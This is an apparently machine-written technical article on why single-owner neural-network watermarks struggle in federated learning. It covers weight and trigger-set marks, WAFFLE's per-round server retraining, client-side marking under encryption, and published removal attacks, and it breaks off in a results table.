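# Why neural-network watermarks made for a single owner fail in federated learning

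## How a single-owner watermark works, and how federated training differs

A neural-network watermark is a hidden signal that a model's owner puts into it so that they can later show that another model is a copy. A neural network stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, a long list of numbers that training adjusts a little at a time. Producing good weights takes data, computing time and expertise, but anyone with access to the file can easily copy them. A watermark gives the owner evidence of copying but does not prevent it, much as a hidden pattern in a photograph helps a photographer show that someone has republished it.

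Detecting a watermark requires its key, a secret that the owner chooses when marking the model. The survey *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides watermarking into construction, where the owner ties a message to the key inside the model, and verification, where somebody applies the key to a suspect model and compares the result with the message. White-box verification requires the suspect model's parameters, while black-box verification requires only the ability to send the model inputs and see its answers, which is often all an outsider has.

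Researchers designed the classical watermarking methods for a company that trains a model on its own data and machines, marks it, and then sells it. In federated learning, many participants, called clients, each train a shared model on private data that never leaves them, and a server repeatedly combines their results. *WAFFLE* (Tekgul, Xia and colleagues, 2020), which describes an early method for marking federated models, gives Google's keyboard suggestions and Apple's voice recognition as examples of federated learning. Nobody sees all the data, and clients receive working copies of the model long before it is finished. This changes who can insert, check and remove a watermark.

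### Bits in the weights

In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Uchida, Nagai and colleagues hid a string of bits in the parameters of one layer of an image classifier. Such a layer consists of filters, small blocks of weights, and anyone can shuffle the filters without changing what the network computes, provided the next layer gets a matching shuffle. So the owner first averages the filters into a single vector $w$, which comes out the same in any order. The owner then draws a secret matrix $X$ of random numbers, with one row for each bit and one column for each entry of $w$. This matrix is the key. To read bit $j$, the owner multiplies row $j$ with $w$ entry by entry, adds up the products and looks at the sign:

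$$b_j = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \sum_i X_{ji} w_i \ge 0, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

If training took no account of $X$, the signs come out like coin flips. To make them spell a chosen message, the owner adds a second term to the loss, the quantity that training drives down:

$$E(w) = E_0(w) + \lambda E_R(w)$$

$$E_R(w) = -\sum_{j=1}^{T}\left[b_j \log y_j + (1-b_j)\log(1-y_j)\right], \qquad y_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i X_{ji} w_i\Big)$$

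Here $E_0$ measures mistakes on the ordinary task, $T$ is the length of the message, and $b_j$ is now the bit the owner wants in position $j$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the mark (0.01 in the experiments). Differentiating $E_R$ shows what it does to the weights. At every training step it moves $w$ in the direction

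$$\sum_j (b_j - y_j)\, X_j$$

where $X_j$ is row $j$ of the key. A bit that already reads correctly by a wide margin contributes almost nothing, and a wrong one contributes a lot.

As a toy example, let the weights be $w = (0.2, -0.5, 0.1)$ and the key row be $(1, 1, -1)$. The products add up to $-0.4$, so the extracted bit is 0. Suppose the owner wants a 1. Then $y = \sigma(-0.4) \approx 0.40$, and a gradient step of size 0.5 adds about 0.3 times the key row to $w$, changing the weights to about $(0.5, -0.2, -0.2)$. The products now add up to about $0.5$, so the bit is 1.

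A real network has far more weights than its task needs, so training can usually satisfy both terms of the loss at once. Uchida and colleagues put 256 bits into a layer whose averaged vector had 576 entries. The marked network misclassified 7.97% of its test images, compared with 8.04% for the same network without a mark. But once the message has more bits than $w$ has entries, the mark fits badly or accuracy suffers.

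Marking the network during training mattered a great deal. Embedding a mark with no wrong bits in an already trained network, by changing its weights directly without the ordinary task in the loss, raised the test error to 10.57%. Someone who has only the finished weights and cannot train them further is in a much worse position to mark a model.

### Secret questions with odd answers

An owner can't check a weight watermark if a thief runs the copied model behind a web service and never reveals its parameters. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, proposed marking the model's behaviour instead. They gave random labels, such as "automobile", to 100 abstract images unrelated to the classifier's task, and added two of these images to every training batch of 100 ordinary ones. The network learned its task and also memorised the 100 arbitrary labels. The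 images and their labels together form the trigger set, which serves as the watermark's key. This kind of watermark is also called a backdoor watermark, because attackers use the same technique to plant hidden misbehaviour in models.

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the marked model gave the chosen label for all 100 triggers and classified 93.81% of ordinary test images correctly. An unmarked model matched 7 of the 100 triggers and classified 93.42% of the test images correctly. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, an unmarked model matched 1 trigger. Both trigger counts are about what guessing would give.

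### How many matches make a proof

Since an unmarked model will hit some of the labels by luck, verification comes down to a hypothesis test. The hypothesis to knock down is that the suspect model has nothing to do with the key. The p-value is the probability that such a model would match the key at least as well as the suspect did. Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019), in *DAWN*, a marking method for models behind a web service, treat each trigger as an independent guess among $m$ classes. With $n$ triggers, the probability of $k$ or more chance matches is then

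$$P(\text{at least } k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} \left(\frac{1}{m}\right)^{i} \left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{n-i}$$

With 100 triggers and ten classes, an unrelated model should match about ten of the trigger labels. The probability that it matches 16 or more is about 4%. For 20 or more it is about 0.2%, and for 47 or more it is about $3.6 \times 10^{-21}$.

Tekgul and colleagues set their threshold at 47% to keep the chance of a false match below $2^{-64}$, or about $5.4 \times 10^{-20}$, a standard borrowed from cryptography. (Strictly, 46 matches would be enough, at $2.8 \times 10^{-20}$.) The allowed chance of a false match has to be much lower than the 5% common in statistics because someone who checks a million models against a thousand keys makes a billion comparisons, and a 5% rate would produce about fifty million false accusations.

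The threshold depends heavily on the number of classes. Adi and colleagues moved a watermarked model from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, to CIFAR-10, then restored the original output layer to check the watermark. Only 24% of the triggers still worked. That would prove little with ten classes, but with 1,000 the probability of matching 24 or more of 100 triggers by chance is below $10^{-49}$.

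The figure of $2^{-64}$ assumes that an unmarked model's answers to different triggers are independent. Adi and colleagues drew images and labels at random partly so that no trigger would reveal anything about another. Tekgul and colleagues instead used ten noisy images per class, and all ten share one pattern. If an unmarked model gave the same answer to all ten images of a pattern, the test would amount to ten guesses instead of a hundred, and the chance of passing 47% would be about 1 in 600. An unmarked model may not behave that way, but it is safer to check by first running the triggers on many unmarked models.

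The other condition is that the owner fixed the key before seeing the suspect model. Otherwise, anybody with access to a model could feed it odd pictures, record its answers and present the list as a "key" that matches perfectly. Adi and colleagues therefore have the owner publish a commitment to the trigger set on a time-stamped public record, which hides the triggers but prevents the owner from changing them later. At least in their basic scheme, the owner can use the key only once, because proving ownership to a judge reveals the triggers, and anyone who has seen them can retrain the model to answer them differently.

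The same test works for a weight watermark, and the odds of a chance match are more predictable. Because the rows of $X$ are random and independent, each bit read from an unrelated model matches the message with probability one half, whatever the weights are. In Uchida and colleagues' unmarked network, 53.1% of the bits were wrong. The probability that all 256 bits match by luck is $2^{-256}$. Two wrong bits hardly weaken the evidence, since the probability of at most two errors by luck is still only about $2^{-241}$.

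### Removing a mark

A thief who suspects a watermark will try to make it undetectable while keeping the model useful. The difficulty is keeping it useful, since setting every weight to zero would remove any mark. The same three removal attacks appear in nearly every evaluation.

Fine-tuning trains the stolen model further on whatever data the thief has, with no loss term to maintain the watermark. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero, on the theory that the task doesn't need them but the watermark might. In distillation, the thief trains a new model to imitate the marked model's answers. A weight watermark should not carry over, because the new model has its own weights. The odd answers to trigger questions may not carry over either, because the thief never asks those questions.

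Early tests suggested that single-owner watermarks could survive changes to the model. All 256 bits of the mark by Uchida and colleagues survived fine-tuning, as well as pruning of 65% of the layer's weights; pruning 80% flipped two bits. The trigger sets of Adi and colleagues held up well under four kinds of fine-tuning when they were used from the start of training. Triggers added to an already trained model were weaker, and on CIFAR-100 the harshest fine-tuning, which resets the output layer and retrains the whole model, removed much of the mark. After further training on STL-10, another image collection, a marked CIFAR-10 model still classified 72% of its triggers as intended.

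Uchida and colleagues also tried a fourth attack, overwriting, in which the thief writes a second mark over the first. In preliminary tests, a new 256-bit message did less damage in a larger layer. It corrupted 30.9% of the old bits in the layer whose averaged vector had 576 entries, and 0.4% in a layer with four times as many.

Szyller and colleagues called existing watermarks ineffective against distillation, because the thief, not the owner, trains the copy. Their method puts the watermark in the service's answers instead. The service deliberately returns a wrong label for fewer than 0.5% of each customer's queries, so a customer who trains a copy on the answers also trains the watermark into it.

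Results since then are mixed. *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning* (2025) cites 2024 work that removed most marks under certain fine-tuning settings, and reports that no earlier mark was known to have a guarantee against the attack. Newer schemes do well in their own tests. The weight watermark in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) stayed fully detectable after up to 100 epochs (passes over the data) of fine-tuning all parameters. Fine-tuning and pruning weakened the trigger-set mark in *SEW* (2026) only at settings that had already ruined the model's accuracy.

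These results depend a lot on what the experimenters count as fine-tuning. In *ComMark* (2025), the attacker also trains for 100 epochs but changes only the last layer, which a watermark can survive much more easily.

*Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) gives perhaps the most useful picture, because it reports results for the same mark in three language models. In Qwen, the mark survived every attack. In LLaMA, its survival depended on the training text. In Pythia, it disappeared after more than one epoch of fine-tuning on new text. Surprisingly, distillation did the least damage, leaving the mark detectable in five of six cases. The detection threshold there was a p-value of 0.05, though, which for 100 triggers and ten classes would correspond to 16 matches, not 47. So as of late 2026, a well-made mark often survives these attacks, but whether a particular mark will survive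 in a particular model has to be tested.

### One round of federated averaging

All of this supposes a single training run that the owner can steer. In the usual federated setup, which Lansari, Bellafqira and colleagues (2023), in *When Federated Learning Meets Watermarking*, lay out in their survey, training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server sends the current global model $w^{t}$ to a random sample $S_t$ of the clients. Each of them trains it for a few passes over its own $n_k$ examples and sends back the result, $w_k^{t+1}$. The server then averages what it receives. The most common rule, federated averaging or FedAvg, gives each client a weight in proportion to its data:

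$$w^{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k^{t+1}, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

The server sends the new average to a new sample of clients and repeats the process, often for hundreds of rounds. Tekgul and colleagues' experiments used 100 clients with 500 or 600 images each, and ten clients chosen at random took part in each of 100 to 250 rounds. A given client therefore missed nine rounds in ten on average, but the chance that it never received the model over 100 rounds was about 3 in 100,000.

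Now suppose that one client wants to leave a mark. Let $K$ clients with equal amounts of data take part in the round, and let one of them add a change $\delta$ to the weights it would otherwise have sent. The average becomes

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k + \delta\right) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k + \frac{\delta}{K}$$

Averaging divides the client's change by $K$. Reading a bit of a weight watermark involves only multiplying and adding, so the client's effect on the bit's margin is also divided by $K$. In the toy case above, the owner moved the sum from $-0.4$ to $+0.5$. If the owner is one of ten clients, the average moves by only 0.09, to $-0.31$, and the bit still reads 0.

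Repeated participation helps somewhat. Suppose the client pushes the sum all the way to $+0.5$ each time it takes part, and the other nine clients leave the sum alone. Each participation then closes a tenth of the remaining gap, and the bit flips at the sixth, which takes about 60 rounds if the server picks the client one round in ten. The assumption about the other clients is also generous, because they train on their own data without regard for the mark, which amounts to fine-tuning the marked model between the client's participations.

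No such simple formula applies to trigger sets, because a network's answers don't change in proportion to its weights. The weight changes that encode a trigger set still shrink by the same factor.

Clients collect their own data, so both the amount and the kind vary. One phone may hold thousands of messages in a single language while another holds a few dozen in three. When the amounts differ, the factor $1/K$ becomes $n_k/n$, the client's share of the round's data, so the change from a client with 1% of the data gets a weight of 1% in the average. Differences in kind make the local models drift apart during training, which can considerably reduce the global model's accuracy, as Lansari and colleagues note. Several alternatives to FedAvg were designed to reduce that loss.

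### What the server can see

Keeping training data with the clients does not make it entirely private. A client's update carries traces of the examples used to compute it, and even a server that follows the protocol can sometimes reconstruct training data from the update. Two defenses against this matter a lot for watermarking because they limit what the server can do as well as what it can learn.

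Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates but not the individual updates. A common method uses masks that cancel in the sum. Suppose client A's update is 3 and client B's is 5, and they agree on a secret random number, 7. A sends $3 + 7 = 10$, B sends $5 - 7 = -2$, and the server adds these to get the correct sum, 8, without seeing 3 or 5. Real protocols do this for every entry of the update and for many clients at once, with masks drawn from a range large enough that a masked number reveals nothing about the original.

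With homomorphic encryption, the clients encrypt their updates under a key that the server does not have. The server can still add the encrypted updates, and when a client decrypts the result, it gets the sum of the originals. According to Lansari and colleagues, this requires heavy computation and communication, and it restricts the server to linear operations such as sums and weighted averages. The server therefore can't check the updates for outliers.

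Under secure aggregation, the server still ends up with a readable global model and could in principle train a watermark into it. Under homomorphic encryption, the server cannot read the global model, so it can neither train it further in the ordinary way nor check whether it contains a watermark.

### Five assumptions of the classical methods

The weight watermark and the trigger set, as their inventors described them, take five things for granted, and federated training can break every one.

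1. There is one owner and one mark. The message or the trigger set speaks for a single party, and any other mark in the model counts as an attack. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) relays the objection that the scheme of Adi and colleagues leaves no room for more than one. Their paper does in fact consider several: an owner can embed spare trigger sets and reveal a different one at each proof. A second party's trigger set appears there too, but only as an adversary's attempt to claim the model.

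2. The owner holds the training data. Adi and colleagues state this outright. Their triggers go into the same batches as the ordinary examples, and the ordinary loss, which protects accuracy while the mark goes in, needs those examples as well.

3. The owner controls every training step and can read the weights. The extra loss term acts on the weights at each step, and it can't act on weights that the owner may not see.

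4. Nobody else holds a copy before the marked model is released. If the marking is complete by the day of release, it makes no difference at which point in training it happened.

5. An attacker can act only on the finished model. Fine-tuning, pruning, distillation and overwriting all start from a model that the thief had no part in training.

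## Marking the model at the server, once or in every round

A company that trains its keyboard model on customers' phones is much like the classical owner. It chose the network, it runs the server or pays somebody to run it, and nobody disputes that it owns the model. But it doesn't hold the training data, and its customers have copies of the model long before training ends. Tekgul and colleagues worked out how these two differences affect a trigger set. Their method, WAFFLE, was the first watermark for federated learning.

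In the setting Tekgul and colleagues consider, the owner designs the network and receives the finished model, the clients train it, and an aggregator on the server averages the clients' updates. The owner shares the trigger set only with the aggregator. They treat the aggregator as incorruptible, even when it runs on the owner's own machines, and the clients as potential attackers. An app can try to hide the model from the phone's user, but a determined user can reverse-engineer the app and read the weights in every round the phone joins.

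### Too early or too late

One popular way to make triggers is to stamp a logo on some training images and give them wrong labels. A federated owner has no training images to stamp. Abstract pictures of the kind Adi and colleagues used avoid this problem, but their method also mixed the triggers into batches of ordinary images, which the server doesn't have either.

The clients have ordinary images and could add the triggers to their own batches. But they would then hold the key, and a thief among them could use it to train the mark away. Having only a few trusted clients add the triggers would mean changing the training setup and the averaging rule to treat those clients differently.

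That leaves the server, which can train on the triggers alone. The obvious times to do this are before the first round and after the last one.

If the server marks the model before the first round, the network at first gives the intended answer to every trigger. The clients then train it on ordinary images for hundreds of rounds, which amounts to a very long, unintentional fine-tuning attack. Tekgul and colleagues tested this with 100 clients and evenly spread data. Averaged over four kinds of trigger set, the final model answered about 27% of the triggers as intended on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and about 15% on CIFAR-10, both below the 47% threshold for proof.

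The training schedule hardly mattered. The lightest schedule had 250 rounds with one local pass each. The clients processed as many images as in 25 passes over all of CIFAR-10, and the mark ended at 15%. The heaviest had 100 rounds with 20 local passes each, equivalent to 200 passes over the dataset, and the mark ended at 16%.

On CIFAR-10 the mark was gone, since an unmarked model matches 15 or more of 100 triggers about 7% of the time. On MNIST some of the mark remained, since an unmarked model would match 27 or more triggers only about once in 800,000 tries if its answers are independent. That is decent evidence in a single case, but far short of the $2^{-64}$ standard.

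If the server marks the model only after the last round, the released model carries a complete mark, but Adi and colleagues found that such a mark is weaker than one present from the start. The bigger problem is that the server has to send the unmarked model to ten clients to run the last round. Any of them can save that copy, which is nearly as accurate as the final model.

Tekgul and colleagues argued this point without measuring it, and judging by later results, they seem to have understated the problem. In a TU Wien thesis, *Black-box Model Watermarking in Federated Learning*, Sakhnovych (2024) trained unmarked models with 20 clients, all active in every round. With data spread evenly across the clients, the CIFAR-10 model reached 82.2% accuracy after ten rounds and 87.1% after fifty, so a thief who saved the round-ten copy would lose less than five points of accuracy. The MNIST model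 reached 95.5% after five rounds and 99.0% by the end. The CIFAR-10 network was pretrained on ImageNet, which speeds up training. Still, an owner who marks the model only at the end may leave clients with dozens of valuable unmarked copies rather than one.

### Renewing the mark in every round

WAFFLE therefore marks the model at the start and repairs the mark in every round. The procedure has two parts.

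Before the first round, the server trains the randomly initialised network on the trigger set until it classifies every trigger correctly. With the paper's own triggers, this took 25 passes over the 100 images for the MNIST network and 30 for the CIFAR-10 network.

After each averaging step, the server trains the new average on the triggers again until the model gets 98% of them right, or for at most 100 passes, and then sends the model out. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is a twentieth of what the clients use. The server has no ordinary images to help preserve the model's accuracy, so it has to keep its changes small.

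This gets around the dilution that a single client faces. The server adds its change $\delta$ to the weights $w$ after the averaging, so the change arrives whole. It also survives the next averaging, because every client starts from a copy that already contains it. If client $k$'s local training adds $\Delta_k$, the next average over $K$ clients is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(w + \delta + \Delta_k\right) = w + \delta + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k$$

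All of $\delta$ is still there. The last term, the clients' ordinary training, weakens the mark, but one round of it does limited damage. Since the round starts from a fully marked network, the server usually has only a little to repair. The server makes this repair after averaging, so it can replace the averaging with another rule for combining the updates.

The owner has to make the triggers without training data, using only the size of the network's input images and the list of classes, which the owner chose. For each class, WAFFLE generates a random pattern with its own colour, shape, orientation and position, adds it to ten images of random noise, and labels all ten with that class. The shared pattern helps the network learn the trigger set quickly.

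With this procedure, the final models answered about 99% of the triggers as intended on both datasets. The mark passed the 47% threshold before the model began to do well at its real task, so the clients never held a valuable unmarked copy. With the pattern triggers, the largest loss of accuracy was 0.2 points on MNIST and under 0.7 on CIFAR-10. The extra computation was about 3%, measured as the server's retraining passes divided by the clients' training passes. This probably overstates the extra computation, because a server pass covers 100 images and a client pass covers 500 or 600.

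Clients' data is rarely spread evenly, so Tekgul and colleagues also gave each client images from only two of the ten classes. Training needed more rounds, but the mark still reached 99% or 100%, and accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the unmarked model's. The extra computation on CIFAR-10 was 2% to about 4%.

Sakhnovych's re-run gave mostly similar results. With pattern triggers and evenly spread data, her marked models were as accurate as the unmarked ones, and the mark's final accuracy was 98% or higher. With two classes per client, marked models averaged 93.6% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 97.1% for unmarked models, though the results varied a lot between runs. *FedRight* (2023), which proposes a rival method, found a somewhat larger accuracy loss for WAFFLE, averaging 0.94%.

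The two experiments disagree on whether patterns in the triggers reduce retraining. Tekgul and colleagues found that triggers of pure noise, with no pattern, needed the least retraining, though on MNIST the model then took twice as many rounds to reach 99% accuracy. In Sakhnovych's experiment on MNIST, pure noise needed about 1,570 passes over the trigger set, compared with about 63 for pattern triggers, and one of her three pure-noise runs failed. She could not tell how Tekgul and colleagues had counted their overhead. Unlike her, they had also lowered the learning rate for pure noise on MNIST to keep the model from diverging. Her result is more intuitive, since a network can learn a hundred unrelated noise images only by memorising each one.

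### How many thieves it takes

In these experiments, a removal attack succeeds if the model's accuracy falls below 47% on the triggers and drops by less than five points on its real task. A single client with 1% of the data failed to remove the watermark. After 100 passes of fine-tuning, the model still gave the intended answer on at least 88% of the pattern triggers. Pruning lowered trigger accuracy below 47% only when it removed enough neurons to ruin the model as well, more than 70% on MNIST and about 50% on CIFAR-10.

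The most dangerous attack used Neural Cleanse, a technique for finding backdoors. For each class, it searches for a small patch that makes the network assign that class to any image. A class that needs an unusually small patch probably has a backdoor. The attacker then adds the patch to ordinary images with correct labels and retrains the network to unlearn the association. On MNIST the search found nothing unusual. On CIFAR-10 it found signs of a backdoor, but in at most three of the ten classes, and the patches looked nothing like the real patterns. Tekgul and colleagues therefore made the attacker stronger by assuming it knew that each class had a different pattern. One client could then reduce watermark accuracy to between 25% and 35%, but the model's accuracy on its main task fell by about ten points.

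More data makes every attack easier, so the authors tested attacks by increasingly large groups of clients that pooled their images. They estimated that fine-tuning would succeed only if half of all clients took part, and pruning with retraining only if 40% did. Reconstructing the triggers took 40% of clients on MNIST but only 10% on CIFAR-10.

The 10% figure depends on how much accuracy a thief will give up. With ten clients pooling data, the accuracy loss was 4.8 and 4.9 points under two of the training schedules, and 5.5 and 7.2 under the other two. With five clients, the smallest loss was 5.1 points. A thief who accepted a six-point loss would need half as many partners.

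Tekgul and colleagues thought that even ten partners were unlikely to collude. To pool their data, the thieves would have to show each other private images, which is risky when the others are also stealing the model. Registering many fake clients doesn't help, because the attack needs plentiful and varied data, which fake clients don't add. Attacks in which the thieves trained together through their own federated procedure, without sharing data, also failed.

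The argument works for a keyboard model trained on a million phones. But WAFFLE also acknowledges that anyone with more than 10% of the data could remove the mark alone, and such a share is not unusual in federated learning. If eight hospitals train a model together, the average hospital has 12.5% of the data. The hospitals would probably also want to own the model, which WAFFLE doesn't provide for.

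A thief who runs the model as a service can more easily leave the mark in place and refuse to answer the triggers. The triggers are images of noise, which look very little like photographs, so the thief can train a detector to spot them. In the CIFAR-10 test with evenly spread data, one client's detector caught 64% of the triggers, leaving 36, and wrongly flagged only 0.8% of ordinary images. If the service answers the flagged triggers at random, about six more will match by chance, for a total of 42, which is below the threshold of 47.

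Tekgul and colleagues nevertheless list this attack as needing 50% of the clients. That number comes from their test with data spread unevenly across clients, in which a single client's detector also flagged 53% of ordinary images and would have made the service useless. They reasonably consider uneven data more realistic, but the main removal results come from evenly spread data, where one client was enough to escape the check.

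### A client that keeps its old copies

The tests above gave the thief only the final model. A client that has followed the training also has the copies it saved along the way, and Sakhnovych studied what it could do with them. Her passive attacker trains as instructed, never shares data, and doesn't delete anything.

Her first attack is a subtraction. Suppose the owner starts from a public network instead of random weights, as owners often do to save training. The client can download the same public weights, $\theta_{\text{start}}$. The first model that the server sends out, $\theta_{\text{marked}}$, differs from them only by the mark, because no client has trained it yet. So the client computes the difference and takes it out of the final model:

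$$\theta' = \theta_{\text{final}} - \alpha\left(\theta_{\text{marked}} - \theta_{\text{start}}\right)$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets how much the attack removes. With pattern triggers and evenly spread CIFAR-10 data, $\alpha = 1.25$ lowered watermark accuracy from 98% to 24% and the model's accuracy by less than one point. By the usual two criteria, the attack succeeded on all six CIFAR-10 models with pattern triggers and on the three MNIST models with evenly spread data, but failed on the three MNIST models with uneven data. An owner can block the attack by starting from secret random weights, which makes training longer.

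Her second attack reconstructs the triggers without the starting weights. It works like Neural Cleanse, but searches for whole images instead of small patches and runs on early copies of the model. An early WAFFLE copy has learned the triggers well but has barely learned the real task, so an image that it confidently labels "3" tends to look like the trigger for 3. By the third round in her MNIST example, the same search produced something closer to a handwritten 3. The thief gives the reconstructed images new labels and retrains the final model on them.

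She tried this on 47 marked models, covering four kinds of trigger. Pruning the final model removed the mark from 16, and reconstruction from the final model alone removed it from 21. Combining images reconstructed separately from two saved copies removed it from between 24 and 32 models, depending on which two copies the attacker used. A thief doesn't have the triggers and so can't tell which pair works best, but every pair did better than the final model alone.

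These results count against WAFFLE, but they don't fully refute the earlier ones. Each of her 20 clients had 5% of the data, five times a client's share in the original experiments. She also counted an attack as successful if it worked at any of several strengths, whereas a real thief would have to choose one without knowing which would work. On the other hand, her attackers each worked alone, while Tekgul and colleagues needed five clients to pool that much data, and their attackers still lost more than five points.

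The awkward part is that the vulnerability comes from WAFFLE's own remedy. Marking the model fully before training protects every later copy, and it also hands the clients a nearly pure sample of the mark. Sakhnovych's fix is to raise the target for the mark gradually, in step with the model's accuracy on the clients' data:

$$t_i = \min\left(\frac{a_i}{g}\, T,\; T\right)$$

Here $T$ is the full target (98% in WAFFLE), $a_i$ is the best accuracy the clients have reported by round $i$, and $g$ is the accuracy at which the model becomes worth stealing. If $g$ is 80% and the model has reached 40%, the server's target is 49% of the triggers. A copy stolen early carries a weaker mark, which matters little because the copy is not worth much.

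The rising target weakened attacks that search for images on which two saved copies agree, but not attacks that reconstruct images from each copy separately. It also increased the server's work. She found that marks a client trains in alongside its own data resisted pruning and reconstruction better than the server's marks did.

### Networks that the retraining breaks

For CIFAR-10, Tekgul and colleagues chose a version of VGG16 without batch normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through a network using the mean and variance of the data seen in training. Many image classifiers have these layers. In *FedTracker*, Shao, Yang and colleagues (2022) applied WAFFLE to versions of AlexNet and VGG16 that included them. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 86% to around 30% for AlexNet, and from about 90% to between 21% and 26% for VGG16.

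Part of the explanation is that a network trained only on triggers gradually forgets what it learned about photographs. Batch normalisation makes this much worse, because noise images have a very different mean and variance from photographs, and its layers adjust to the noise.

Shao and colleagues made two changes. They froze the batch normalisation layers during the server's retraining, and they restricted the direction of each retraining step. The server keeps a running total $m$ of how the clients' training has moved the global model since the first round. It treats this as the direction that is good for the real task. If a proposed retraining step $s$ points against $m$, the server removes the part that does so:

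$$\tilde{s} = s - \frac{s \cdot m}{m \cdot m}\, m \qquad \text{when } s \cdot m < 0$$

With $m = (2, 0)$ and $s = (-0.1, 0.3)$, for instance, the step becomes $(0, 0.3)$, which still moves the model towards the mark but no longer undoes any of the clients' progress. The server can compute $m$ from successive global models, without looking at any individual client's update.

After these changes the models lost less than one point of accuracy. The mark worked on roughly 80% to 100% of the triggers, which in most settings was somewhat below WAFFLE's 99% but still far above the threshold. Freezing the layers seems to account for most of the improvement, because the restriction on direction added at most 3.2 points, while the collapse had been more than fifty. Sakhnovych, whose networks had no batch normalisation, found that the restriction made no real difference on CIFAR-10. On MNIST it mostly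 increased the amount of retraining, and with uneven data all three of her pure-noise runs failed.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning*, went further. Their objection to WAFFLE's retraining is that it spreads small changes over all the weights, including the ones that the real task relies on. Their server sets aside a small fixed part of the network for the mark, and the retraining may change nothing else. The average loss of accuracy was 0.54%. (They keep the reserved part out of the averaging as well, so that each client's copy can carry a different mark.)

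### Whom the scheme trusts

WAFFLE also assumes, among other things, that clients don't interfere with training. Tekgul and colleagues reason that a thief wants the most accurate model possible, and sabotage would lower the accuracy of the thief's own copy. That argument applies to lasting damage, but perhaps not to a brief disruption. Sakhnovych points out that a client could wreck the global model on purpose, so that the server has to mark it again from scratch. The client would then have copies from just before and just after the new marking, which the subtraction attack needs. She did not test this.

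Another assumption is that the model has one owner. Tekgul and colleagues suggest that several owners could each receive their own part of the trigger set, but leave the details to future work. With ten classes, an owner needs at least 20 triggers to bring the chance of a false match below $2^{-64}$, and 20 are enough only if the model gives all of them their assigned labels. A set of 100 can therefore serve at most five owners. More owners would need a larger set, which may reduce the model's accuracy.

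The biggest assumption is that the server can be trusted. Whoever runs it knows every trigger, so they could retrain the model to forget the triggers, or sell an unmarked copy and leave the clients with no evidence that they helped build it. This is a serious risk when the clients are partners and a contractor runs the server, but it hardly matters when the company that owns the model runs the server, because the company would only be harming itself.

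Later schemes still assume a trusted server. *Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning* (2025) notes that WAFFLE's way of making triggers without data became the baseline for many later server-side marks. *EmbTracker* (2026), a scheme for language models, lets the server collect its own data instead of assuming it has none, but still describes the server as benign. *FedOT* (2026), which marks image generators, also trusts the server, and its list of threats still includes clients who store intermediate global models and pass them on.

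All of these methods also need a server that can read the model. If encryption prevents this, only a client can add a mark.

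## Marking from the client side when the server sees only encrypted updates

WAFFLE's server has to read the model's weights to retrain them on the trigger set. Hospitals that train a model together may prefer homomorphic encryption, which keeps the server from reading the weights. *Secured federated learning model verification* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2021) therefore has a client embed the watermark, and *Watermarking in Secure Federated Learning* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2022) develops the method further.

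### How a client plants the mark

The marking client trains on its own data with the trigger images mixed in. This avoids one of WAFFLE's difficulties, because the client has ordinary images to keep the model accurate while it learns the triggers. But averaging then divides the client's change by the number of participants.

To make up for this, the client enlarges its update before encrypting it. If $G$ is the global model it received and $L$ is its copy after local training, it sends

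$$U = \lambda\,(L - G)$$

Liu and colleagues recommend $\lambda = N/n$, where $N$ is the number of clients and $n$ is the number that take part in each round. Suppose all clients have equal amounts of data, and write $\Delta_c$ for the marking client's change and $\Delta_k$ for the others'. The new global model is

$$G' = G + \frac{1}{n}\Big(\lambda\,\Delta_c + \sum_{k \ne c}\Delta_k\Big)$$

With 100 clients and ten per round, $\lambda$ is 10, which cancels the division by ten. The client's whole change reaches the global model, but only in the one round in ten that it joins. Averaged over all rounds, its influence is $\frac{n}{N}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{n} = \frac{1}{n}$, the same as that of an ordinary client that never misses a round. The rule therefore makes up for absences, but it also undoes the dilution only in some settings. When every client takes part in every round, $\lambda$ is 1 and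 the rule has no effect.

Encryption makes the scaling hard to detect because the server can only add the updates, not read them. If it could read them, it might notice one ten times the usual size.

Liu and colleagues used images of random noise as triggers. Yang and colleagues changed the triggers because a network has trouble learning many different labels for unrelated noise images. They divided the image into a grid and assigned one cell to each class. To make a trigger for a class, the client takes a training image and puts noise in that class's cell, so the network only has to learn where the noise is.

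The secret key is a permutation that assigns each cell to a class. The triggers must follow from the key by a known rule, which is meant to stop anyone from making up a key after seeing the model's answers. To prove ownership, the client goes to an arbiter, who queries the suspect model with the triggers and counts the matches.

A 4-by-4 grid with ten classes would allow about 29 billion possible keys, but a thief with a copy of the model doesn't have to guess the whole key at once. The thief could put noise in each of the 16 cells in turn, on their own images, and see which label comes up. That works only if the network responds to any noise in the right cell, not just the particular noise used in training. Yang and colleagues report that their mark resists typical removal attacks, but this search tries to find which label goes with each cell.

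### How much scaling is enough

Sakhnovych tested client-side marking in the same setup she used for WAFFLE, with one of the 20 clients doing the marking. All 20 take part in every round, so the recommended $\lambda$ is 1, and she also tried larger values. She used the four kinds of trigger from her server-side tests, not the grid triggers. With data spread evenly, the final models gave the intended answer on these percentages of the triggers:

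| Trigger images | CIFAR-10, λ = 1 | CIFAR-10, λ = 10 | MNIST, λ = 1 | MNIST, λ = 10 | MNIST, λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 13 | 89 | 12 | 30 | 59 |
| Abstract images | 26 | 100 | 13 | 55 | 80 |
| Noise with a pattern per class | 81 | 100 | 76 | 100 | 100 |
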